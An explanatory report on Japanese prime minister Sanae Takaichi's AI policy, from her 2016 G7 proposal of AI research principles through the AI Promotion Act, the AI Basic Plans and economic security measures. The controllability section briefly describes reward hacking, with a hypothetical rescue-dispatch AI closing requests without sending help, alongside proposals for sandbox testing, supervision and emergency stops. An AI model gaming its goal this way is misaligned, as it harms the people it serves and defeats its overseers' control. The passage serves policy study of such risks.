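# Sanae Takaichi's AI policy, from communications minister to prime minister of Japan

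## Takaichi's government posts and how Japan makes AI policy

Sanae Takaichi, a politician of Japan's conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), has been prime minister since 21 October 2025. She began working on AI policy about ten years ago, when she ran the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting and local government. In April 2016 she asked the other members of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, to discuss common principles for AI research and development. She later held the science and economic security portfolios, and as prime minister she chairs the body that directs AI policy for the whole government. Throughout, she has held that AI needs common voluntary principles and that Japan needs its own AI capability.

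Each position has its own terms. Non-binding rules, which Japanese officials often call soft law, are principles and guidelines that governments ask companies or one another to follow, with no legal penalty for ignoring them. Economic security means protecting a country from harm or pressure that comes through supply chains, technology and infrastructure, and building strengths that other countries depend on. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), summarising Japan's first national AI plan, used the usual Japanese labels for these aims: "autonomy" for not depending on others, and "strategic indispensability" for being hard to do without.

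### The posts and the AI work that came with them

| Dates | Post | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 – September 2007 | Minister of state for science and technology policy and for innovation, among other briefs | No AI title |
| September 2014 – August 2017 | MIC minister | The ministry's expert panels on AI and networks |
| September 2019 – September 2020 | MIC minister | The ministry's continuing AI work |
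| August 2022 – October 2024 | Economic security minister, also responsible for science and technology policy | AI as a part of science policy, with no AI title |
| Since October 2025 | Prime minister | Chair of the AI Strategic Headquarters |

From 2022 to 2024, Takaichi was responsible for science and technology, economic security, intellectual property and space, according to her official career record (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *TAKAICHI Sanae*). She did not hold an AI strategy portfolio. No such title appears in that record or in the Cabinet Office's April 2024 list of ministers' duties. A parallel list from the Cabinet Secretariat (2023) has only economic security and the protection of state secrets under her name.

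Takaichi still dealt with AI as science minister, because the Cabinet Office handled it largely under science policy. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that works on evaluating the safety of AI systems, opened in February 2024 while she held that post. Her successor as science minister presented the government's new AI law in July 2025 (Kiuchi, 2025, *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies*). Her own first cabinet has a separate AI title. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of Ministers* names Kimi Onoda as minister of state for artificial intelligence strategy, as well as for economic security and science.

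### What MIC controls, and why it took up AI

The government created the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) in January 2001 from several older bodies, including the posts and telecommunications ministry and the home affairs ministry. MIC says it handles local government finance, elections, fire and disaster prevention, communications, broadcasting and the post. It also grants licences to operators, according to globalEDGE's *Japan*, a business guide from Michigan State University.

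Takaichi's best-known dispute as communications minister concerned the ministry's power over broadcasters. In February 2016 she said that the government could order broadcasters off the air for politically biased programmes. She said she was describing existing law. The Broadcasting Act requires political fairness, and the Radio Act lets the minister suspend a station. Critics saw a threat because the minister who holds that power would also judge what counts as fair, and the US State Department later wrote of concerns about growing government pressure on critical and independent media. The dispute resumed on 2 March 2023, when Hiroyuki Konishi, an opposition member of the upper house, said he had obtained a government document indicating that Shinzo Abe's government may have meant to put pressure on broadcasters critical of the LDP while Takaichi was the minister. She called the document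 fabricated and vowed to resign from parliament if it proved genuine. On 7 March the ministry confirmed that its officials had written it, and opposition members called on her to resign. She refused, maintaining that the remarks it attributed to her were invented and that the burden of proof lay with Konishi. The ministry's confirmation did not establish whether the officials had recorded her words accurately, and her defence has since rested on that question.

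The ministry came to AI through its telecommunications work. In February 2015, five months after Takaichi arrived, MIC convened a study group on the future of communications technology under Jun Murai of Keio University. A year later, the ministry's research institute set up a second panel under Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo, with 36 members from engineering, law, economics and philosophy. At its first meeting, the panel decided to focus on what it called "AI networking" and renamed itself accordingly.

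The panel defined "AI networking" as building and improving communications networks that have AI as a component. The definition appears in its interim report of 15 April 2016, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (roughly, "the wisdom network society that AI networking opens up"). The panel acknowledged that some AI runs without a connection, but it reasoned that most such systems could be connected, and in time would be, so it treated AI in general as part of networks.

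It expected the change to come in four stages. In the first, each AI system works alone, perhaps over the internet, and helps people. In the second, AI systems link up and coordinate whole areas of social life automatically. In the third, they extend people's physical and mental abilities, and in the fourth, people and AI networks live side by side. *ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議について* (2016), a slide set from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the same month, matches risks to these stages. Accidents, crime and breaches of privacy arise from the first stage, unintended events caused by many different AI systems mixing on one network from the second, and loss of human control only in the fourth.

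Seen this way, AI poses an old problem for telecommunications regulators, whose authority ends at the border even though the services cross it. The expert panel that succeeded Sudo's made this argument in its 2017 draft guidelines for AI developers, published by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). Because services that use AI cross borders over networks as other communications services do, the panel wrote, countries should share non-binding guidelines reached through open discussion. In *Towards AI Network Society*, Tsuchiya (2018), a MIC official, gave an international audience the same reason for holding the discussion between countries.

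The argument also served MIC's interests. The education and science ministry and the economy ministry were both working on AI in 2016, under a joint research arrangement with MIC, and defining AI as a component of communications networks placed it clearly within MIC's area of responsibility. It is hard to judge from outside how much of the argument came from conviction and how much from rivalry between ministries, but the point about borders holds either way.

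### What officials and experts write, and what a minister adds

Japanese ministers write little of the policy issued under their names. Before the administrative reforms that began in 2001, the LDP and the bureaucracy ran policy in partnership and the cabinet had a relatively small role, according to the essay *Japan's Problematic Administrative Reform*. Senior officials remained powerful afterwards. *Executive Capacity*, an assessment of Japan by SGI, a project that compares how countries are governed, discusses Abe's premiership of 2012 to 2020. Its evaluators judged that the ministries' planning units had limited influence compared with the bureau chiefs and the administrative vice-ministers, who are the top civil servants.

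Expert panels come in at the start of the process. Some have a basis in statute, while others are informal bodies that a ministry convenes for advice on a new subject. Officials pick the subject, invite the members and supply the secretariat, then turn the panel's report into guidelines, a budget request or a bill. Japanese political scientists have long complained that ministries tend to script the discussion in such councils. MIC's AI panel was not obviously under the ministry's control, since many of its members were independent academics, but two of the 36 held posts at the institute that ran it.

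The LDP's policy council and its General Affairs Council must then both approve a government bill before it goes to the Diet, Japan's parliament, and they can rewrite it or stop it. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research considers the heads of these two councils, along with the party's secretary general, more powerful than ministers. It adds that the party often prevails when it disagrees with a proposal from a minister's advisory panel. Takaichi became head of the policy council in December 2012 and again in October 2021. By that ranking, she may have had more say over legislation in those periods than she had as a minister. Guidelines need no bill, so a minister who favours non-binding rules can act without the two councils' approval.

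Unusually clear records help divide the credit for the proposal that Takaichi made to the G7 communications ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016. In June 2015 Murai's study group had already put principles for research and development first among five urgent tasks. On 15 April 2016 Sudo's panel, whose timetable noted the G7 meeting of 29 and 30 April, published eight such principles. The handout that went with Takaichi's proposal, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, follows the panel's list closely. Its principles four to eight concern robustness, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability, which the panel had listed in the same order two weeks before.

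Experts and officials came up with the wording. As a minister, Takaichi could make a request to other ministers, which they could not, and she did so at a meeting Japan was hosting. According to Tsuchiya, the other countries agreed. It is unclear from the dates whether she asked for the work on principles or officials brought it to her, since she had been in office for only five months when the first study group met. She can fairly claim credit for deciding to take a technical panel's idea to the G7 when few governments were talking about it.

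MIC again used an advisory panel for the follow-up. Later in 2016 it set up the Conference toward AI Network Society, a larger group with members from industry as well as universities and observers from other government agencies. On 28 July 2017, six days before Takaichi left the ministry, MIC announced the result, nine principles with commentary, in its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017).

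### From separate ministries to the AI Strategic Headquarters

In 2016 three ministries shared responsibility for AI policy, and none could direct the others. The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates work across ministries, has since taken the lead. Its expert AI Strategic Council and a study group on institutions did the preparatory work for a law. According to Kiuchi's summary, the study group's recommendations included stronger strategic leadership "to oversee the whole picture" and a single government strategy. The Cabinet Office's two reasons for legislating were that Japan was lagging in both developing and using AI and that many citizens were worried about it.

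On 28 May 2025 the upper house passed what is usually called the AI Promotion Act, a law to promote AI research, development and use (The Japan News, *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*, 2025). Ten of its articles deal with the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister belongs to (official English text, Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related*, 2025). The Headquarters draws up the AI Basic Plan, the government-wide plan that the Act requires, and can ask government agencies for the cooperation it needs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* treats the Headquarters as the centrepiece of the new arrangements.

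This system was already in place when Takaichi became prime minister. Her predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba, chaired the first meeting of the Headquarters on 12 September 2025, and the ministers already had a draft of the plan (Sakamaki, 2025, *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act*). She took office less than six weeks later. Her cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025, and the Cabinet Office (2026) has since issued a version dated 14 July 2026. Some of the first plan must therefore be the work of Ishiba's officials, so the later version is more clearly her government's own.

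Her position is still far stronger than it was in 2016. As MIC minister, she could direct one ministry and had to persuade the rest. As prime minister, she chairs the Headquarters, which includes the whole cabinet. The ministries are still involved, but MIC is now just one of thirteen government bodies that support AISI, along with four research institutes.

The minister for AI strategy has day-to-day responsibility for AI policy. Onoda held the post for the first eleven months of Takaichi's premiership, along with science and economic security, much the same portfolios that Takaichi held from 2022 to 2024. In the reshuffle of 17 September 2026, Takaichi gave AI strategy to Toshiharu Furukawa, the new digital minister, who also took over science, space and cybersecurity, but not economic security.

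## The case for shared voluntary principles, 2016–2020

As communications minister, Takaichi hosted a meeting of the G7's ministers for information and communications technology (ICT) on 29 and 30 April 2016 in Takamatsu, a city on the island of Shikoku. It was their first meeting in 21 years. Most of the agenda concerned internet access, cybersecurity and the flow of data across borders, but Takaichi, as host, added AI.

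### The eight principles

The Japan Times (2016) reported her plan two weeks before the meeting. In its handout at the meeting, MIC asked only that countries begin discussing a guideline for developers to take into account, modelled on the existing privacy and security guidelines of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Some early coverage had made the plan sound stricter. The Nation, in *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers*, wrote of international rules with which AI developers "will have to comply".

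The sheet had one line for each principle. The panel filled in the detail in June 2016, and officials reprinted its notes in MIC's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017), a paper on the issues it had put out for public comment. In Takaichi's order, the principles were:

1. Transparency: people should be able to verify and explain what a networked AI system does. The panel suggested keeping records of its behaviour, showing how it reaches its conclusions and avoiding "black box" algorithms.
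2. User assistance: the system should help its users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
3. Controllability: humans should be able to control the system. The panel worried about different AIs interfering with one another on a network, about users or outsiders altering an AI, and about an AI altering itself. Its possible remedies included an emergency stop and limits on what the AI could do or connect to.
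4. Security: the system should be robust and dependable.
5. Safety: the system should not endanger the lives or bodies of users or anyone else. The panel wanted designers to deal with this from the start, partly by keeping a machine's inherently dangerous features to the minimum it needs.
6. Privacy: the system should not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
7. Ethics: researchers and developers should respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
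8. Accountability: researchers and developers should answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

Takaichi's public case for this list was mainly about AI's benefits, although most of the list is about preventing harm. At the closing press conference, she said people expected AI to "some day match human intelligence" and that it would bring "revolutionary change to our society and economy" (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*, 2016). She said the G7 should therefore pool its wisdom with the wider world so that AI contributed to human prosperity. She wanted the G7 to lead, with the OECD and other international organisations, in assessing AI's effects and developing principles, with industry and academics taking part. She did not describe any particular danger from AI.

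None of the other seven delegations mentioned AI in their opening remarks. Ed Vaizey, the British minister, discussed it only when a reporter asked him about the eight rules. He called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said Britain would like to help refine the principles.

### What the other countries agreed to

The ministers' Joint Declaration (G7, 2016) mentions AI once, in a list of emerging technologies that also includes 5G and robotics. The ministers promised to encourage research on these technologies and to take their social and economic implications into account. The declaration contains no AI principles and no plan to write any.

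The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' own summary of the same day, *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), is just as careful. It uses "we agreed" for cybersecurity, data localisation and bringing 1.5 billion more people online, but "Japan proposed" for a study of AI's effects, linked to a discussion of possible principles.

Tsuchiya's later statement that the participating countries "agreed to her proposal" fits these texts only if the proposal was her request for a discussion. The expert panel described it that way in its MIC draft report of June 2017, writing that Takaichi proposed that the G7 countries lead international discussion of AI's effects and of development principles, and that the others agreed. Takaichi herself claimed only general support for further discussion when she spoke to reporters after the first day, according to The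 Japan Times (2016).

The other governments agreed to talk, but they did not adopt the eight principles or commit themselves to a guideline. This modest result was what Takaichi had asked for, and it gave MIC a reason to continue drafting.

### How eight principles became nine, and softer

The Conference toward AI Network Society first met in October 2016. It took public comments from 28 December to 31 January and held an international symposium in March 2017 before finishing the Draft AI R&D Guidelines that July. The one new principle, collaboration, is that developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect and work with other systems.

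Officials put collaboration at the top of the list to emphasise the benefits of AI. Hitoshi Mitomo, the group's deputy chair, had warned that dwelling on risks would leave an unhappy impression. One argument for putting collaboration first was that people who cite a few principles as examples usually take them from the top, and would then mention a benefit as well as risks. MIC's paper also set out the case for starting with transparency and controllability, which, unlike connecting systems, are problems specific to AI.

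The change in the verbs probably matters more than the extra principle.

| Principle | Takamatsu, April 2016 | Draft AI R&D Guidelines, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to whether people can verify inputs and outputs and explain judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
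| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | Pay attention to security |
| Safety | Take care that the system does not endanger life or body | Take care that the system does not harm life, body or property through actuators or other devices |

The safety principle became somewhat broader because it now covered property. The other three became weaker. A developer who thought hard about control but failed to achieve it would not meet the 2016 wording, but could reasonably claim to have followed the 2017 wording.

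The guidelines were non-binding from the start. The panel reasoned that AI was changing quickly and that rules written around one technique could hold back another. It also wanted to protect academic freedom and avoid overburdening developers. Toshiya Jitsuzumi, an economist on the panel, argued that nobody could foresee what was coming and that the text should leave later generations room to decide. This approach had support abroad. A committee of Britain's House of Commons had concluded in 2016 that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation, and participants at the March symposium broadly favoured soft law.

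In December 2016, officials had considered incentives for following the non-binding principles. Governments could make the principles a condition of public purchasing or research grants. An independent body could certify AI systems whose developers volunteered for it. People who relied on the certificate could face less legal liability if the system caused harm, and part of that liability would move to the service provider or developer. The panel did not include these ideas in its 2017 outline of what governments should do, which covered encouraging dialogue and supporting research.

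### Developers' objections

Some commenters feared that vague guidelines would discourage ordinary software development, and they asked the panel to define AI. The panel had avoided doing so because researchers disagreed about the definition. It now defined AI as software that can change its own outputs or program through learning while in use, along with any system containing such software. MIC explained in the draft report that learning can create risks that the developer finds hard to foresee or contain. The definition covered the machine learning already on the market and could extend to future human-level AI.

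Others said that a company supplying only the AI software could not guarantee the safety or controllability of a whole product. The panel accepted this, and MIC replied to the comments that the principles applied to the complete system and were addressed to its developer.

One panel member also warned that a high standard of transparency would hold back AI development and proposed "reasonable transparency", since nobody could fully explain a deep-learning system's judgments. The panel adopted much the same standard. According to the summary in MIC's *報告書2017（案）* (2017), it did not expect developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and told readers to take trade secrets into account.

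These answers gave industry most of what it wanted, which is not surprising given that executives from Google, Microsoft, IBM, Fujitsu and Hitachi sat on the group or its subcommittees. But Toshio Iwamoto, president of the IT services company NTT Data, suggested that once AI networks became basic infrastructure, it might be necessary to keep AI below a certain standard from connecting to them. That would have required something close to a licensing system.

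In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks made a similar complaint about definitions, this time concerning a separate set of principles that the Cabinet Office was preparing. It wanted the government to specify which information systems each part of the discussion concerned.

### What controllability asks of a developer

The panel studied, among other uses, an AI system that helps direct rescue work after a disaster. Under the 2017 draft, the developer of such a system should try to test its controllability before release, checking both that it is formally consistent and that it works properly in substance. In their December 2016 paper, officials had listed specific problems to look for, including use for a purpose the designer had never considered and reward hacking, in which an AI meets its stated goal in a way its designer did not intend. For instance,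 a system that scored points for closing rescue requests might close them without sending anyone.

The officials proposed that the developer first experiment in an environment closed off from outside networks if loss of control was likely or its likelihood uncertain. After release, humans or another trustworthy AI should be able to supervise the system and to stop, disconnect or repair it. Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer on the panel, pointed out that an emergency stop can itself cause accidents, so the developer would also need a procedure for handing control back to people. The panel suggested deciding in advance how much error to tolerate in the rescue system's predictions and which decisions to leave to the system.

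This was serious work for a telecommunications ministry in 2016. Its officials cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a paper on AI accidents by Dario Amodei and colleagues, both now standard reading in AI safety. The draft is more cautious. It keeps testing and supervision but calls for supervision only as far as the chosen technology allows, and it omits the 2016 phrase "by humans".

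It also leaves out research in a sealed laboratory or a secure sandbox, partly out of respect for academic freedom. The panel assumed that risks would be unlikely to spread from such a place, so the exemption is sound only if the containment works. Officials had considered advising developers to prepare for the principles before connecting a system to the outside, which would have partly addressed this weakness.

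### MIC's work between and during her terms

By the time Takaichi left MIC in August 2017, the panel had recognized that guidelines for developers were not enough, because an AI that learns can change after its developer hands it over. The panel recommended a companion text for users, including companies that build services on other people's AI.

The companion text took two years. In 2018 the panel produced draft principles for AI use, which MIC again described as non-binding and intended for international discussion. The panel finished the guidelines in August 2019, according to MIC's timeline. Takaichi returned to the ministry the next month, so she can take some credit for starting this work but not for completing it.

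Takaichi's second term produced less that was new, and she made no proposal in 2020 comparable to the one at Takamatsu. The panel's main publication was a report of 21 July 2020 on bringing AI into society safely, securely and reliably. According to the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA, 2021), the report brought together evidence from experts and discussed how organisations should govern AI. It was a reference work for people putting AI to use.

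### Did Takamatsu lead to the Hiroshima AI Process?

As prime minister, Takaichi has presented this history as continuous. Noriko Horiuchi, a state minister at MIC, read out Takaichi's message to an international meeting in Tokyo on 15 March 2026. In the English version, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), Takaichi recalled proposing discussions in 2016 that led to the "AI R&D Guidelines". She added that Japan was guided by the same principles when it launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. The Japanese original, *広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (2026), is less precise. It goes directly from her proposal at the ministers' meeting to the compiling of "AI development principles", so a reader could easily conclude that the G7 had approved them. Neither version mentions that the 2017 guidelines were a draft.

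The early steps are well documented. In November 2016 two members of MIC's panel presented their work at an OECD forum on AI, and in May 2017 the ministry reported to the OECD's digital economy committee. By MIC's account, delegates at both meetings supported further discussion. In September 2017 the G7's ICT and industry ministers, meeting in Turin, wrote of "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu" and cited the Japanese guidelines as an example of the work that followed. This statement is the best evidence for Takaichi's claim, because it comes from the other governments as well as her own. MIC and the OECD held a joint conference on AI in Paris that October.

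The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them at its Osaka summit in June. The OECD's five headings cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Ken Sakamura, a computer scientist at Toyo University, gives Japan a good deal of credit, writing in *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit* that the discussions that began after Takamatsu led to the OECD and G20 principles.

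The order of events is right, but it does not show how much the Japanese text contributed. By 2017 many groups were writing similar lists. The panel surveyed work by the White House, the European Parliament and the engineering association IEEE, and used it to prepare the draft. It also studied the Asilomar principles, a 23-point list that more than 3,600 people had signed. That list came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, and it also includes human control, safety and transparency. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (Iino, 2024) includes a timeline for Japan's economy ministry, which shows that the European Union published its own ethics guidelines a month before the OECD principles. The OECD would quite possibly have adopted something similar without Takamatsu, although perhaps later.

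The spread of generative AI was the more immediate cause of the Hiroshima AI Process. G7 leaders called for it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, when Fumio Kishida was prime minister and Takaichi was economic security minister. By December the G7 had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, these organisations should, among other things, test models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on the models' limits, protect them from theft and share information about incidents. The G7 described the principles as building on the OECD's, but they had other sources as well. In an action plan earlier in 2023, which the Cabinet Office (内閣府) summarised, the G7 welcomed cooperation with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum.

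Takaichi's claim is therefore accurate as a description of Japan's approach, which has been to use its turns in the G7 chair to seek common principles without legal force. The evidence does not show that the Hiroshima text came from the eight principles. Their clearest successor is a set of Japanese guidelines for businesses. MIC and the economy ministry created it in 2024 by merging the 2017 draft, the 2019 guidelines for users and a later economy ministry text, as they explained in *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方について* (2024).

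Countries outside the G7 can support the Hiroshima principles through a voluntary Friends Group, which began at an OECD meeting in May 2024. It had 59 member countries and regions in November 2025, according to MIC's *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025). The same people still work across these institutions. For example, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to MIC, chaired both the Friends Group and the OECD's digital policy committee when he gave a talk that month (Iida, 2025, *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況*).

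In 2024, G7 ministers agreed to develop a way to monitor whether companies follow the code, and the OECD has run the resulting reporting system since February 2025. Companies voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The Friends Group's plan for 2026 includes workshops on the system and a study of how it fits with national rules, according to MIC's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Fujitsu and NTT are among the companies that signed up to share information on governance and transparency.

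Fumio Shimpo, a law professor on MIC's panel, had suggested a similar system in 2016 in which governments would report each year, in a comparable form, on how well developers were following the principles, whereas companies report on themselves under the Hiroshima system.

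## The case for Japan's own AI capability, 2022–2026

Takaichi makes two arguments for Japan having its own AI developers. Her security argument is that a country that runs its ministries, factories and defence on foreign AI is vulnerable if the supplier cuts off access or mishandles its data. Her growth argument is that AI could help a country with a shrinking workforce produce more.

The security and growth arguments can lead to different policies. A government focused on security would choose Japanese models and computers even when foreign ones are better or cheaper, while one focused on growth would use whatever works best now. In much of its AI policy, Takaichi's government tries to achieve both security and growth.

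### Economic secrets and computing power

In her first run for the LDP leadership, in 2021, Takaichi promised a law to stop sensitive technology from leaking to China. She lost, but as economic security minister she took a related bill through the Diet, which passed it on 10 May 2024. The law created a security clearance system for economic secrets. The government can designate as secret information it holds about critical infrastructure and the supply of essential goods, and only people who pass a background check may handle it. The check includes criminal record, finances and drinking. Anyone who leaks the information faces up to five years in prison.

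Japan already had a state secrets law for defence, diplomacy, spying and terrorism. The new law covered many more company employees. Takaichi argued for it partly on commercial grounds, saying Japanese companies were missing out on foreign government contracts and joint research because they lacked staff with security clearances.

The law does not single out AI. It could protect a ministry's study of weak points in the software that runs a power grid, but not a company's privately funded model, whose protection depends on trade secret law and export controls. Her government's science plan, 内閣府's *第7期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画*, deals more directly with laboratories. It treats science as part of national security and calls for stronger "research security" to keep important technology from leaking.

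Computing power became an economic security matter in the same period. A law from May 2022, three months before Takaichi became economic security minister, let the government subsidise supplies of goods it considered essential. In December 2022 the cabinet put semiconductors and cloud computing on the first list of these. The economy ministry then used the law to help pay for AI computers, offering five companies up to 72.5 billion yen in April 2024. Takaichi was responsible for the law, but the economy ministry chose the companies.

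Takaichi lost the 2024 leadership election to Ishiba and won the next one, in October 2025. In that campaign she promised "crisis management investment", her term for state-backed spending to reduce national risks, in areas including AI and semiconductors. In her first policy speech as prime minister, she adopted the previous government's aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in.

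Takaichi set out the growth argument in detail on 24 June 2026, at a joint meeting of her two main economic councils. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, she said that Japan matched other countries in innovation and labour efficiency but lacked domestic investment. She blamed excessive austerity and reliance on supplementary budgets, which last a single year and leave companies unable to plan. She thought Japan could compete in physical AI, which controls robots, vehicles and machines, because it had plenty of workplace data and a strong manufacturing base.

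Japan does have the manufacturing base, but the data is a less certain advantage because it helps only if companies make it usable and are willing to share it.

### From the first AI Basic Plan to the second

The first AI Basic Plan, of December 2025, presented AI as a response to population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. It aimed to increase the use of AI, develop it in Japan, make it trustworthy and prepare society for it. According to press reports on the draft, the government wanted half the population, and eventually 80%, to use AI, and hoped to attract about 1 trillion yen of private investment in AI research and development.

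Japan started well behind the United States in AI use and investment. In MIC's survey for fiscal 2024, 26.7% of respondents in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. Researchers at Stanford University put private AI investment in Japan at about $0.9 billion in 2024, against $109 billion in the United States.

The government began with its own staff, making a generative AI service called GENAI available to 180,000 of them. But it acknowledged in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. This is little evidence of how well the first plan worked, because that plan came at the very end of 2025.

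Takaichi's AI Strategic Headquarters finalized the draft of the second AI Basic Plan on 10 July 2026, and the cabinet adopted it four days later (Cabinet Office, *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan*, 2026; MLex, *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty*, 2026).

Its main programme is "AI transformation", or AX, which means redesigning an organisation's decision-making and work around AI instead of adding AI to existing routines. The government gave the spread of agentic AI, systems that plan a task, carry it out and check the result, as its reason for the change. 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), an April policy paper from her party, the LDP, had already proposed AX as the way to an "AI-driven" state.

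The plan relies on two kinds of AI. Vertical AI is built for one industry or kind of work, and in her statement of 10 July, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi named three groups of fields for it:

- fields that can reshape industry or make Japan more competitive, such as AI robotics;
- fields where AI can reduce workloads and ease labour shortages;
- strategic fields, such as defence and cybersecurity.

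An interim strategy released the same day divided these into 19 fields for intensive support, including drug development and police work, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026).

Officials expect vertical AI to make physical AI easier to develop. A shipyard, for example, might first use software that learns from experienced workers' records and helps plan repairs. The accumulated records and corrections could later help train a robot to do some of the work. This order is sensible because software is quicker to introduce than machinery, although records of a welder's decisions don't show how the welder's hands moved.

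For physical AI, Takaichi told the economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, to build a domestic development platform, support research and mass production, help businesses buy robots, and set up a world-class robotics centre. The plan also covers robot parts, including motors, speed reducers, sensors and batteries. In its investment roadmap, the government aims for more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040, worth 20 trillion yen, which would make Japan a third force alongside the United States and China.

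The security argument appears in the plan as "AI Sovereignty", which still allows the use of foreign AI. The government wants to avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company, partly by running several models so that it can switch between them. It also wants more independence in government, defence and critical infrastructure, and wants other countries to need Japanese chips, equipment and materials.

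The plan also covers data rules. A 2026 amendment to the privacy law lets organisations share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. It sets penalties for breaking these conditions. On 10 July, Takaichi also announced a review of the AI Promotion Act and a stronger AISI.

### AI's part of the 370 trillion yen

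The most often cited figure for Takaichi's strategy is more than 370 trillion yen of investment by fiscal 2040. It covers 62 products and technologies in 17 fields, including medicines, video games and fish farming. The AI and semiconductor field accounts for 101.6 trillion yen, a little over a quarter of the total. The breakdown is in the Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野の「主要な製品・技術等」における官民投資額*, from the June meeting.

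| Item | Expected public and private investment by fiscal 2040 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductors for physical AI and similar systems | 68.0 trillion yen |
| Vertical AI | 23.1 trillion yen |
| Physical AI, especially robots | 10.5 trillion yen |
| Total for AI and semiconductors | 101.6 trillion yen |

Two-thirds of the total is for chips. Some of the spending AI needs falls under other fields, notably 32.7 trillion yen by fiscal 2035 for cloud services, data centres and storage batteries.

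Officials produced these figures, none of which is a budget, by asking leading companies about their investment plans and adding up the answers. Where there were too many companies to ask, or the plans did not extend far enough into the future, they extrapolated from market trends. To estimate the state's share, they made mechanical assumptions about how much support a technology needs at each stage, but they did not publish the split between state and private money.

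How much of the 101.6 trillion yen taxpayers would provide is unknown. The closest figure for state spending is an illustration from the same meeting, in which the Cabinet Office modelled an extra 10 trillion yen a year, in real terms, across the whole growth strategy. Multiplying this by 15 years would not give the state's share of the 370 trillion, because Takaichi said that the 10 trillion was not a ceiling and that it came on top of separately funded special accounts.

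The government approved the strategy in July and relaxed long-standing spending limits to pay for it (Li, 2026, *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*). Ministries can request money for these investments without the usual cap and for several years at a time.

### October and November 2026

At a growth strategy meeting on 1 October, Takaichi called AI an "accelerator" for the economy and told ministers to produce concrete plans by year-end, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), which cited Japanese reports. Four days later, in her policy speech to the Diet, she warned of an international contest in industrial policy. "If Japan alone hesitates, we risk seeing businesses, jobs and investment flow overseas," she said (Sim, 2026, *‘Those with determination will succeed’*).

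She has also looked for partners. On 28 October she and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, issued joint declarations on economic security and on advanced technology, including AI. Merz said that by working together the two countries could stop major powers from doing whatever they want. Jiji Press's *(Update) Japanese, German Leaders Adopt Economic Security Declaration* (2026) took this to refer to the United States as well as China and Russia. The leaders also agreed to start a regular high-level dialogue on AI and to work towards an AI summit in Japan, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. These talks are useful diplomacy, but they do not reduce either country's dependence on foreign models.

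Japan is also working more closely with the United States. In mid-November it joined the United States, Britain and seven other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and sensitive technology. In *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), Jiji Press described the declaration as aimed at China.

On 25 November the government showed the LDP an outline of the economic security sections of Japan's three main national security documents, which it plans to revise by the end of the year. The revised documents will declare the aim of making Japan a leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). They will also call for less reliance on other countries' AI and for heavy investment in automated driving and physical AI. The aim puts AI capability on a par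 with other defence needs, but it is hard to assess without a measure of AI leadership. Japan could plausibly come third in robotics, although it ranked 14th in private AI investment in 2024.

### Can Japan afford it, and who chooses?

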